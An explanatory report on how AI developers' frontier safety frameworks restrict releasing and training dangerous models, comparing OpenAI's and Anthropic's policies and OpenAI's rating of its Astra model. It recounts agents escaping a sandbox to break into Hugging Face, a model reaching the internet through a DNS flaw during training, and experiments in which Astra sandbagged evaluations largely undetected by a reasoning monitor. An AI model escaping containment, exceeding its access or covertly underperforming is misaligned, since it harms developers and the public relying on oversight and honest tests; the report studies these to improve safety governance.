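# How release restrictions and training restrictions on high-risk and critical-risk AI models are enforced

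## What the two kinds of restriction are

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's public policy on which protections it must have in place at each level of dangerous capability in its models. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policies differ a good deal, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI-testing research organisation METR, reports that they commonly include a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the protections are in place.

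The most important rules in these documents are release restrictions and training restrictions. A release restriction bars the developer from making a model available outside the company until stated conditions are met. A training restriction bars the developer from training or developing the model further until stated conditions are met, even if it never meant to release the model. Either restriction is called a hold while it is in force on a particular model or training run.

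OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the easiest to learn from because it attaches one kind of rule to each of two thresholds, High and Critical, and because the company had to apply both in 2026. OpenAI has since added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but the company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, AI that speeds up AI research, and cybersecurity, where its rules have been tested hardest.

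### The life of a model

A developer starts building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, with pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, until it predicts that text well. The weights are stored as a very large but ordinary set of computer files, and anyone who copies the files has the model.

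Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A model in pretraining only predicts text, whereas a model in RL may write and run code, call tools and work through long jobs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had counted frontier RL runs among its highest-risk work because they can combine an advanced model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

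Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. Engineers test a checkpoint, return to it when a run goes wrong, or start several experiments from it. "The model" in a safety rule therefore refers to a set of files, and someone has to choose which one to assess. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company itself selects "an appropriate checkpoint" if it expects severe risk before release.

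The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model for practical work. Risk rises at this stage because employees can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that reports on an OpenAI post. The last stage is external release, which may mean an app open to everyone, a paid API, access for a few vetted users (trusted access), or publication of the model's weights.

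OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these activities into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed computing environments) because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its makers intend). As the model gains wider access, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

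A release restriction applies at the end of this sequence, while a training restriction applies to the earlier stages, especially RL. Internal deployment is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined deployment as the ways of releasing a technology "for external impact" and development as the activities that enhance it. Under these definitions, an employee who has the model tidy up a database is neither deploying nor developing it. The 2025 version closes part of that gap for cybersecurity by requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a High model. It also requires OpenAI to secure the model properly during development. The High rule is therefore mostly a release restriction, but it also covers some internal use and development.

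In practice, training and release overlap. Developers continue training after a release, and they train a successor while preparing the current model for customers. One family of models can therefore be under a training restriction and a release restriction at the same time.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds both describe model capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability could amplify existing pathways to such harm, and a Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. Models that reach the High threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

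Skilled cyberattackers are scarce and their work is slow, which limits how many attacks take place. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes this limit, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and the writing of code that exploits them. There would then be many more attacks of a familiar kind.

The critical level covers attacks that defenders have not seen and cannot easily prepare for. A model can reach it by finding zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers do not know about and so have not fixed, and turning them into working exploits against many hardened, important systems with no human help. It can also reach it by inventing a new attack strategy and carrying it out against a hardened target, given only the goal. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, described this level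 more simply when speaking to reporters about Astra, the first model OpenAI placed there. She said the model does this across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

OpenAI's framework lists military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical cyber model. Much of the case for a separate training rule is that a company training such a model has to keep it on its own infrastructure, which the model may be able to break into.

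### Rating a model before and after safeguards

Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model without necessarily making it less capable. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what people ask and what the model does, limit who gets access, and protect the weights against theft. Whether the danger rating describes the model with or without these protections matters a lot for enforcement.

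Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, each model would get two risk ratings. Staff would run the same evaluations on a version without safeguards, given extra training for the misuse in question, and on a version with safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or lower with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it was rated High or lower with them. Training could therefore continue on a model rated Critical without safeguards if its rating with safeguards was High.

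The 2025 version abandoned this, and OpenAI now calls re-running capability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach". This may be because a model that refuses every question in a hacking test would score near zero. That score would be little guide to what an attacker could do with a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusals. OpenAI now gives one capability rating, based on tests of a version that almost never refuses, and treats even that result as a lower bound on what a determined user could extract. Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is a separate judgement.

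Good safeguards therefore do not lower a model's rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, which would look like a contradiction under the 2023 scheme. The old condition was a score on a published scale, so an outsider could in principle have re-run the tests. The new condition is a judgment on a body of evidence, which is probably closer to the real question but certainly harder for anyone else to check.

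The rating before safeguards is also useful for deciding how much security a model needs, because refusals and monitoring work only on people who reach the model through the developer's service. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own machines, where nobody is monitoring them, and retrain it until it stops refusing. For this reason, in 2023 OpenAI based its level of security on the rating before safeguards, and distinguished the risk of possessing a model from the risk of its active use.

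### Why there are two rules

A release restriction addresses harm by users. If the worry is that criminals will use the model to write exploits, the developer can prevent this by keeping the model from the public until refusals, monitoring and access checks are good enough. The developer can keep studying and improving the model in the meantime.

A model can cause harm without being released. Someone could steal its weights as soon as the first dangerous checkpoint exists, an employee with the right permissions could misuse it, or the model itself could take actions that nobody authorised. A restriction on release doesn't prevent any of these. OpenAI's framework requires that protections for Critical models hold up against malicious actors inside and outside the company and against misalignment.

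For theft and insider misuse, the case rests on reasoning about what weights are and who can access them. Halting training, however, leaves the existing checkpoint just as attractive to thieves. It stops the developer from creating a more dangerous checkpoint under the same security. A training restriction without better security would therefore miss much of its purpose, and OpenAI's conditions for Critical models accordingly include security controls.

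There have been incidents of AI models taking unauthorised action. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No customer was involved. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that had been running on its public products at the time and reported that they would probably have prevented the attack. The company was testing its own safeguards, so the result should be treated with some caution, but if it is right, the agents were more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been in a product. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its monitoring at the time did not cover all training and internal use that involved tools.

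In a second case, in September, a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, during a training run and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The article also describes a replay of the July activity under the expanded monitoring, in which an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the point when they had got into Hugging Face.

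Timing is part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not yet have finished its safety and alignment training, so it can be capable of harm before it has learned restraint. Capability also grows during training, so a model may start a run below a threshold and end it above. In an example from the 2023 framework, staff discover a better way of prompting and project that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, and the company stops that training until protections are ready. The rule applies to the forecast because the dangerous files already exist by the time the finished model is tested.

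A training restriction pauses a training run until its sandbox is good enough. Better containment takes time to build, and a developer that keeps training in the meantime is running the process before it can be contained properly. The case for improving containment without pausing has some merit. The July replay suggests that monitoring alone might have caught the agents in time, and in 2023 OpenAI called a pause a last resort and exempted work that makes a model safer. People can reasonably disagree about how good the sandbox has to be, and so about how long the pause should last.

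### Releases are public and training is not

A breach of a release restriction is also much easier to see than a breach of a training restriction, because releases are public. Customers get the model, journalists write about it, and rivals test it within hours. A company can also withdraw a released model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

A release restriction can cover only one capability or one class of user. OpenAI, for example, planned to offer Astra widely but limit its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Even then, someone outside the company can use the model and describe what it does.

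Training happens inside private data centres, and outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreement that four evaluation groups needed in order to see OpenAI's model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. The public cannot examine any of these. When OpenAI paused some of its RL training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, the public learned of it from a company post on 18 August that already described the pause in the past tense.

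Until recently, training also had no single control that could stop it. It runs for weeks or months and consists of many separate jobs, such as RL experiments, evaluations and data processing. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's research jobs are decentralised and change often, while the system that serves models to customers is more centralised and already had a way to take a model down. OpenAI had to build a system for stopping research jobs, which gives every job an identity number so that staff or a monitoring system can stop it.

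A training halt can be partial in ways that a release rarely is. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. By early September its largest RL run had resumed, but some smaller experiments had not. There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a company has stopped training a model, because that depends on which jobs the rule covers and whether an evaluation, or a small run meant to test a safeguard, counts as training.

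Enforcement requires a rule clear enough to apply and someone to decide whether a particular model falls under it. The developer must then keep that model from the public, or find and stop the training jobs that the rule covers. Later, the developer must judge whether it has met the conditions for going ahead. Outsiders need a way to check compliance if they don't want to rely on the developer's word, and a government needs a law if it wants more than a company's promise.

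## How developers have written the two rules

To apply a release or training restriction, staff need to know what it forbids, what triggers and ends it, who decides, and which exceptions apply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed these terms since 2023. Some changes that look minor determine whether a company may keep training a particular model.

### OpenAI's 2023 beta

In its first framework, OpenAI based both rules on a model's risk rating with safeguards in place. It could release a model only if that rating was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if the rating was High or lower. The release rule took effect when a model's rating without safeguards reached High, or when staff forecast that it would. The training rule took effect in the same way at Critical. Each restriction ended when safeguards brought the rating down to the permitted level.

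The release rule was less strict than it looks. OpenAI noted that restricting deployment to trusted parties could count as a safeguard, so the company might lower a model's risk rating to Medium by offering the model to fewer people. This makes sense because the risk of misuse depends on who the users are.

The training rule had an exception for "safety-enhancing development". Developers often build safeguards such as refusals by training the model further, so a ban on all training would block some of the work needed to end the ban. However, the beta did not define this term. OpenAI would resume "capabilities-enhancing development" only if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe, but it gave no test for work that improves both safety and capabilities. For example, training a coding model to follow instructions more closely makes it less likely to delete someone's files and also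 makes it a better product. A company in a hurry would have an incentive to call an ambiguous training run safety work.

If a model was rated Critical without safeguards, OpenAI required both a lower rating with safeguards and "dependable evidence" that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. A hacking test can't provide that evidence, because it measures what a model can do when asked.

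OpenAI could change the rules through the same internal process it used to apply them and to make other safety decisions. A team would propose new wording, with the evidence for and against it, and submit the proposal for internal approval. No outsider had to agree, so a company that found a restriction inconvenient could amend the rules to remove it instead of breaking it.

### Sufficient safeguards for High models

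Under version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI may deploy a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff first list the plausible ways the planned deployment could lead to such harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a score it has to reach. They put the results and an estimate of the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.

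OpenAI sets the passing scores for each deployment rather than fixing them in the framework. It also warns readers not to treat its appendix of example safeguards as a definitive checklist. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the misuse safeguards "fine directions" but found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. That seems right, because two careful people could follow the whole procedure with the same evidence and disagree about whether to release the model.

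The specific requirements at High also vary by subject. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI needs strong security and safeguards against misuse before external release. For cybersecurity, it also needs the protections for large-scale internal use. For AI self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls, but the general test of sufficient safeguards still applies before deployment.

### When the Critical halt ends

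OpenAI's rule for Critical models is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Because the safeguards only have to be specified, the halt ends when OpenAI has written down what protection would be good enough, which is much easier than building it. The halt clause doesn't require the company to publish the standard or have outsiders check it.

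Section 4.2 of the framework makes up for much of this by separately requiring Critical models to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI must halt if it has no standard, and may train if it has both a standard and sufficient safeguards. The awkward case is when OpenAI has written the standard but is still building the safeguards.

The more plausible reading is that training has to wait for adequate safeguards, because OpenAI cannot satisfy a requirement for safeguards during development by training without them. A more lenient reading is possible because High models need their safeguards "before they are deployed", while section 4.2 has no matching phrase about finishing the safeguards before training continues. That reading is less plausible because it would let OpenAI train a Critical model with inadequate protection for as long as it was still working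 on the protection. But OpenAI could have settled the matter by writing that the halt ends only once the safeguards are good enough.

After reviewing the evidence on a proposed deployment, OpenAI's internal safety advisers can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. Section 4.2 has no equivalent list of options for a training run.

The halt clause also lacks the beta's exception for safety work. Read literally, it would stop OpenAI from training a Critical model to be safer until the company had written the standard. OpenAI probably didn't intend this. When it moved paused Astra jobs to more secure environments in August 2026, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. Version 2 doesn't define "further development", so the company could argue that the phrase doesn't include safety training, but it would then be relying on an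 exception that it left out of version 2.

Section 4.4 helps to explain why the Critical rules have so little detail. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. The halt was probably a backstop in case a model reached it before the update. However, OpenAI did not commit to making the update in time, and version 2 sets no consequence for failing to do so.

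The model seems to have come first. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks later, and it does not appear to have published a version 3 by the end of November. OpenAI could argue that it specified the missing standard elsewhere, since its announcement of the designation has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, and the halt clause doesn't require the standard to appear in a particular place.

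OpenAI's November document on managing frontier risk may indicate where the rewrite is going. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standards. A rule based on the document's safety reviews between stages could apply to a model before anyone had agreed whether it was High or Critical. OpenAI would still need to publish a standard of evidence for outsiders to know when it had to stop.

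### Moving the thresholds

OpenAI also changed what its restrictions cover by redefining the levels that trigger them. In cybersecurity, the 2023 beta reserved Critical for a model that could produce zero-day exploits "across all software projects" or carry out new attack strategies by itself. Version 2 lowered the exploit threshold to many hardened, critical systems, so the training rule now covers more models.

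In biology the change went the other way. Under the beta, a model was Critical if it gave meaningful help that enabled anyone to create a known biological or chemical threat. Version 2 keeps Critical for models that help experts create highly dangerous new threats, or that can carry out the whole process without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. Helping novices make known weapons is now High, so a model that did this would have triggered the training rule in 2023 but today would trigger only the rules for High.

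OpenAI removed some dangers from the scheme. Under the beta, a model was Critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, given the security in place at the time. Version 2 puts self-replication in a "research category", which OpenAI studies but which doesn't require a halt. If the capability starts to look serious, the listed response is to move it to a category with thresholds.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the criteria for inclusion and that society as a whole would have to deal with many of the risks. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* replied that no response from society could cope with the beta's Critical level, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for ordinary political messaging, which its product rules can cover. The commentary's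 objection is stronger at the Critical level, because those rules govern how customers use a model and do not stop OpenAI from training it.

### One model under both versions

Suppose OpenAI has a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in any software without human help. Without safeguards, it is Critical in cybersecurity under both versions. After the company adds refusals, monitoring and account checks, the model scores High on the 2023 tests. Version 2 does not rate models after safeguards, so under that version the result would only be evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk somewhat.

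| Activity | 2023 beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | Forbidden, because the model is above Medium with safeguards | Permitted if OpenAI judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Release to vetted users | Permitted only if limiting access brings the rating down to Medium | Permitted on the same test as a public release, with limited access counting as a safeguard |
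| Training to make it more capable | Permitted, with tighter security and evidence that the model won't start Critical tasks uninstructed | Halted until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard, then subject to sufficient safeguards |
| Training to make it safer | Permitted | Treated like any other training |
| Large-scale use by staff | No specific restriction apart from security | Requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour |

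For this model, the beta is stricter than version 2 about release but less strict about training, at least at first. Under the beta, in 2023, OpenAI could have kept improving the model for years without being allowed to sell it to the public. Under version 2, it has to stop training until it has a standard, but it can release the model as soon as it judges the safeguards sufficient.

The halt clause in Version 2 would not by itself prevent OpenAI from releasing a finished model that it was forbidden to train, because releasing a model is not "development" in the ordinary sense. In practice, however, the company would struggle to show that its safeguards were sufficient without a standard to measure them against.

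If someone finds a jailbreak that defeats most of the refusals, and the rating with safeguards goes back up to Critical, capability training stops under the beta and safety training continues. Version 2 requires OpenAI to review whether its safeguards are still sufficient, and the outcome depends on how much weight OpenAI gives to the jailbreak. Since refusals don't protect stolen weights, the jailbreak may matter little for the security of the training environment but a great deal for a public release.

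### The marginal-risk clause

Under the marginal-risk clause in version 2, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The reasoning is that a company should consider how much danger it adds to what already exists. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, keeping a similar one from them prevents less harm.

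OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It may then adjust its safeguards only on three conditions:

- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The duty to tell the public is probably the most useful of these, because outsiders can then argue about the decision. The others leave OpenAI a lot of discretion, because the company assesses the overall risk itself and "more protective" could mean only slightly more protective. If a reckless developer kept weakening its safeguards, OpenAI could keep weakening its own, as long as they stayed slightly stronger.

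The clause suits release restrictions better than training restrictions. Anyone with access to a rival's released model can test its refusals, but outsiders can see little of how a rival secures its training runs. The argument about added danger is also weaker for training, because even if a rival trains a dangerous model in an insecure sandbox, OpenAI's own insecure sandbox would add a second place from which a model could escape. OpenAI nonetheless wrote the clause to cover systems that a rival has developed but not released, and to cover Critical capability as well as High.

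When OpenAI's advisers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient. Section 4.2 doesn't require OpenAI to announce this, because OpenAI would not formally have lowered its requirements. This may matter more than the marginal-risk clause, whose conditions make any use of it public.

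### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic began with a broader pledge. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safety and security requirements. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

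Anthropic pledged to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its protections, so the pause would end when the company could comply with its own procedures. Writing a new standard would not have been enough to end it. The pledge is clearer on this point than OpenAI's halt clause.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider it did so because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A narrower commitment seems to have survived. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause now appears to depend on Anthropic's position relative to competitors as well as on the danger of its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)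 has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Much of the new policy concerns disclosure. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals, and Risk Reports in which it argues that its models are acceptably safe.

In one Roadmap goal, set in February 2026, Anthropic undertook to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything that participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, could find between them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting the deadline of 1 January 2027, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that it finished early, on 6 October 2026. Although the goal was specific, its wording did not provide for halting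 any training run or release if Anthropic missed it.

The Risk Reports are closer to a legal argument. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes numbered claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The policy also provides for outside reviewers. Specific claims are an improvement on a bare rating because they give critics something definite to dispute. They still protect less than a pause, because training can continue even after a critic shows that a claim is wrong.

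Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page in May, and the August report lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

### Was the old pledge conditional?

The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee also conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

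A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disputed this account. The commenter said that no Anthropic employee they had spoken with had described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and that Anthropic could have put this condition in the rule if it had been the plan all along. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI developers as worthless.

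Both sides are partly right. A company that reserves the right to change its policy doesn't break the policy by changing it. But a policy can be open to revision and still be unconditional while it is in force, and many people seem to read the pause pledge that way. Competition is also the main reason a developer would want to escape a pause, so a pledge that lapses under competition gives little assurance when people most need it. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause has the same weakness, although OpenAI at least published the conditions for using it in advance.

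In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, also criticises Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework", which supplements the RSP, for having no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model. The list is reasonable evidence of how Anthropic behaves, but it doesn't address what the documents oblige the company to do.

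### A rule with a date in it

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a different kind of rule. It will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next. The table compares this rule with the three older texts.

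| | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Deploying models above Medium, or developing models above High, as rated with safeguards | Deploying High models without sufficient safeguards; developing Critical models further | Training more powerful models | Using a new advanced model to help build its successors |
| Trigger | A rating without safeguards, reached or forecast | A capability rating | Capability outrunning safety procedures | A new advanced model |
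| What ends it | Safeguards that lower the rating | Sufficient safeguards for High; a specified standard, then sufficient safeguards, for Critical | Compliance with the procedures | The passing of 14 days |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, which the board can overrule | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Exceptions | Safety-enhancing development | The marginal-risk clause | A warning that commitments might change if rivals made none | None reported |

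The waiting period needs very little interpretation. Nobody has to rate the model or decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, and someone with access to the company's records could check the dates. The disadvantage is that the 14 days may end before Anthropic has learned anything about the model. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one keeps Anthropic from immediately using a new model to develop the next generation.

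## Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic's 14-day wait begins whenever the company has a new advanced model. OpenAI's restrictions begin only when someone at OpenAI decides that a model is High or Critical, so a late or mistaken decision can leave a dangerous model unrestricted.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. Each test measures a proxy for a danger, such as how well a model can explain why a laboratory experiment failed. In advance, staff set an "indicative threshold" for each test, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical.

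Staff then write up the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive gathers evidence that takes longer and costs more to collect, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model, studies in a real laboratory, or tests by outside evaluators. The SAG judges all the evidence together, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the SAG's recommendation.

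For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The thresholds are based on the performance of human experts. Because Astra refused some questions, OpenAI also calculated what the model would have scored if every refusal had been a correct answer.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
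|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, one of them only after the adjustment, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High. The framework doesn't specify how many tests a model has to pass, so OpenAI had to use its judgement.

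For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI used four different tests, in which the model predicts the results of real experiments. Astra fell short on all of them. In a test on a human protein, for example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI acknowledged that three of these thresholds were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The thresholds are therefore rough estimates of where the danger begins, but a threshold fixed in advance is still useful because it makes an awkward result harder to explain away.

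### Why a training rule needs an earlier decision

Staff can test a finished model before deciding whether to restrict its release, and if testing takes an extra month, the release happens a month later. Restrictions on training have to apply before the model is finished, so staff have to decide from a checkpoint or a forecast whether it has crossed or will cross the threshold.

In its 2023 beta, OpenAI planned to evaluate models before, during and after training, including whenever "effective compute" had more than doubled. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, a training run of the same size counts for twice as much.

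Suppose a developer takes a model it has already evaluated and trains it at a steady rate for 100 days, bringing it to five times its original effective compute. The model reaches twice the original amount on day 25 and four times on day 75, so the doubling rule requires two evaluations during the run. The increase from four to five times is too small to trigger another, but the beta also called for an evaluation after training, bringing the total to three.

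Suppose each evaluation takes two weeks and training continues in the meantime, which the beta didn't forbid. When the first result arrives on day 39, the model has been trained with 28% more effective compute than the checkpoint that staff tested. When the second result arrives on day 89, the gap is 14%.

The wait between evaluations can delay detection more than the time the evaluations take. If this model becomes Critical at three times its original effective compute, it does so on day 50. The evaluation that began on day 25 doesn't detect this, and the next doesn't begin until day 75. The developer learns on day 89 that it should have stopped training 39 days earlier.

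A company could test more often or pause during each test, but both are expensive. The beta also called for acting on forecasts. A forecast can give warning in time, but it is reliable only if the trend behind it continues, and some capabilities appear suddenly. A company under commercial pressure may also prefer a forecast that shows less risk.

Version 2 dropped the doubling rule. OpenAI must now run its automated tests before a deployment, and internal use of any agent that substantially advances the frontier counts as a deployment. OpenAI must also assess an earlier checkpoint, but only if it already expects to find a severe risk during development, which makes the requirement somewhat circular.

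### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. The finding was preliminary, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

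"Cannot rule out" is not one of the SAG's three options under version 2. The closest is requesting a deep dive, although OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. OpenAI designated the model Critical 25 days later, on 1 September.

Astra's most striking score was 100% on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It achieved this even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it, and tries to build a working attack. It gets five attempts and earns full credit if one succeeds completely, so a perfect score doesn't mean that Astra succeeds on every attempt.

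Contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training, was also a problem. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built an internal set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reported that Astra took full control of the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating far less text. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it can't have memorised them.

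Both sets start with a known flaw, but the Critical threshold mostly concerns finding unknown ones. The expert assessments test that more directly. OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both. In the browser, Astra combined the flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to complete control. OpenAI also had Irregular, an outside security company, test the model.

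Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, another benchmark for writing exploits. The threshold also requires working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI's account of the expert work covers one browser and one operating system. The designation still looks right, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software, and a model that can break into both can probably break into a lot else. But a company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued that two targets are not many, and OpenAI's announcement gave no score that would have settled the argument.

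### How a determination can go wrong

A model may score below a threshold because testers failed to draw out what it can do, which researchers call weak elicitation. Astra scored 63.3% on the tacit knowledge test, below the 80% threshold, because it refused many questions. With refusals counted as correct, it scored 90%.

The versions that OpenAI has trained not to refuse don't always score higher than the ordinary ones. On the human protein test, Astra scored 0.35 without refusals and 0.40 in its ordinary version, so OpenAI used the higher figure. Anyone can retrain gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI published its weights, so OpenAI also retrained it in biology and cybersecurity as an attacker might. The SAG concluded that the retrained model still did not reach High. Retraining a model this way is a much better test of what a determined attacker could do than questioning the unmodified model.

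A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A fall of that size would have put Astra's unadjusted score on the unpublished protocols below the threshold for High.

GPT-5.6 Sol could lower its score by the same amount as Astra, but its deliberate errors were easier to detect. When OpenAI told both models to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

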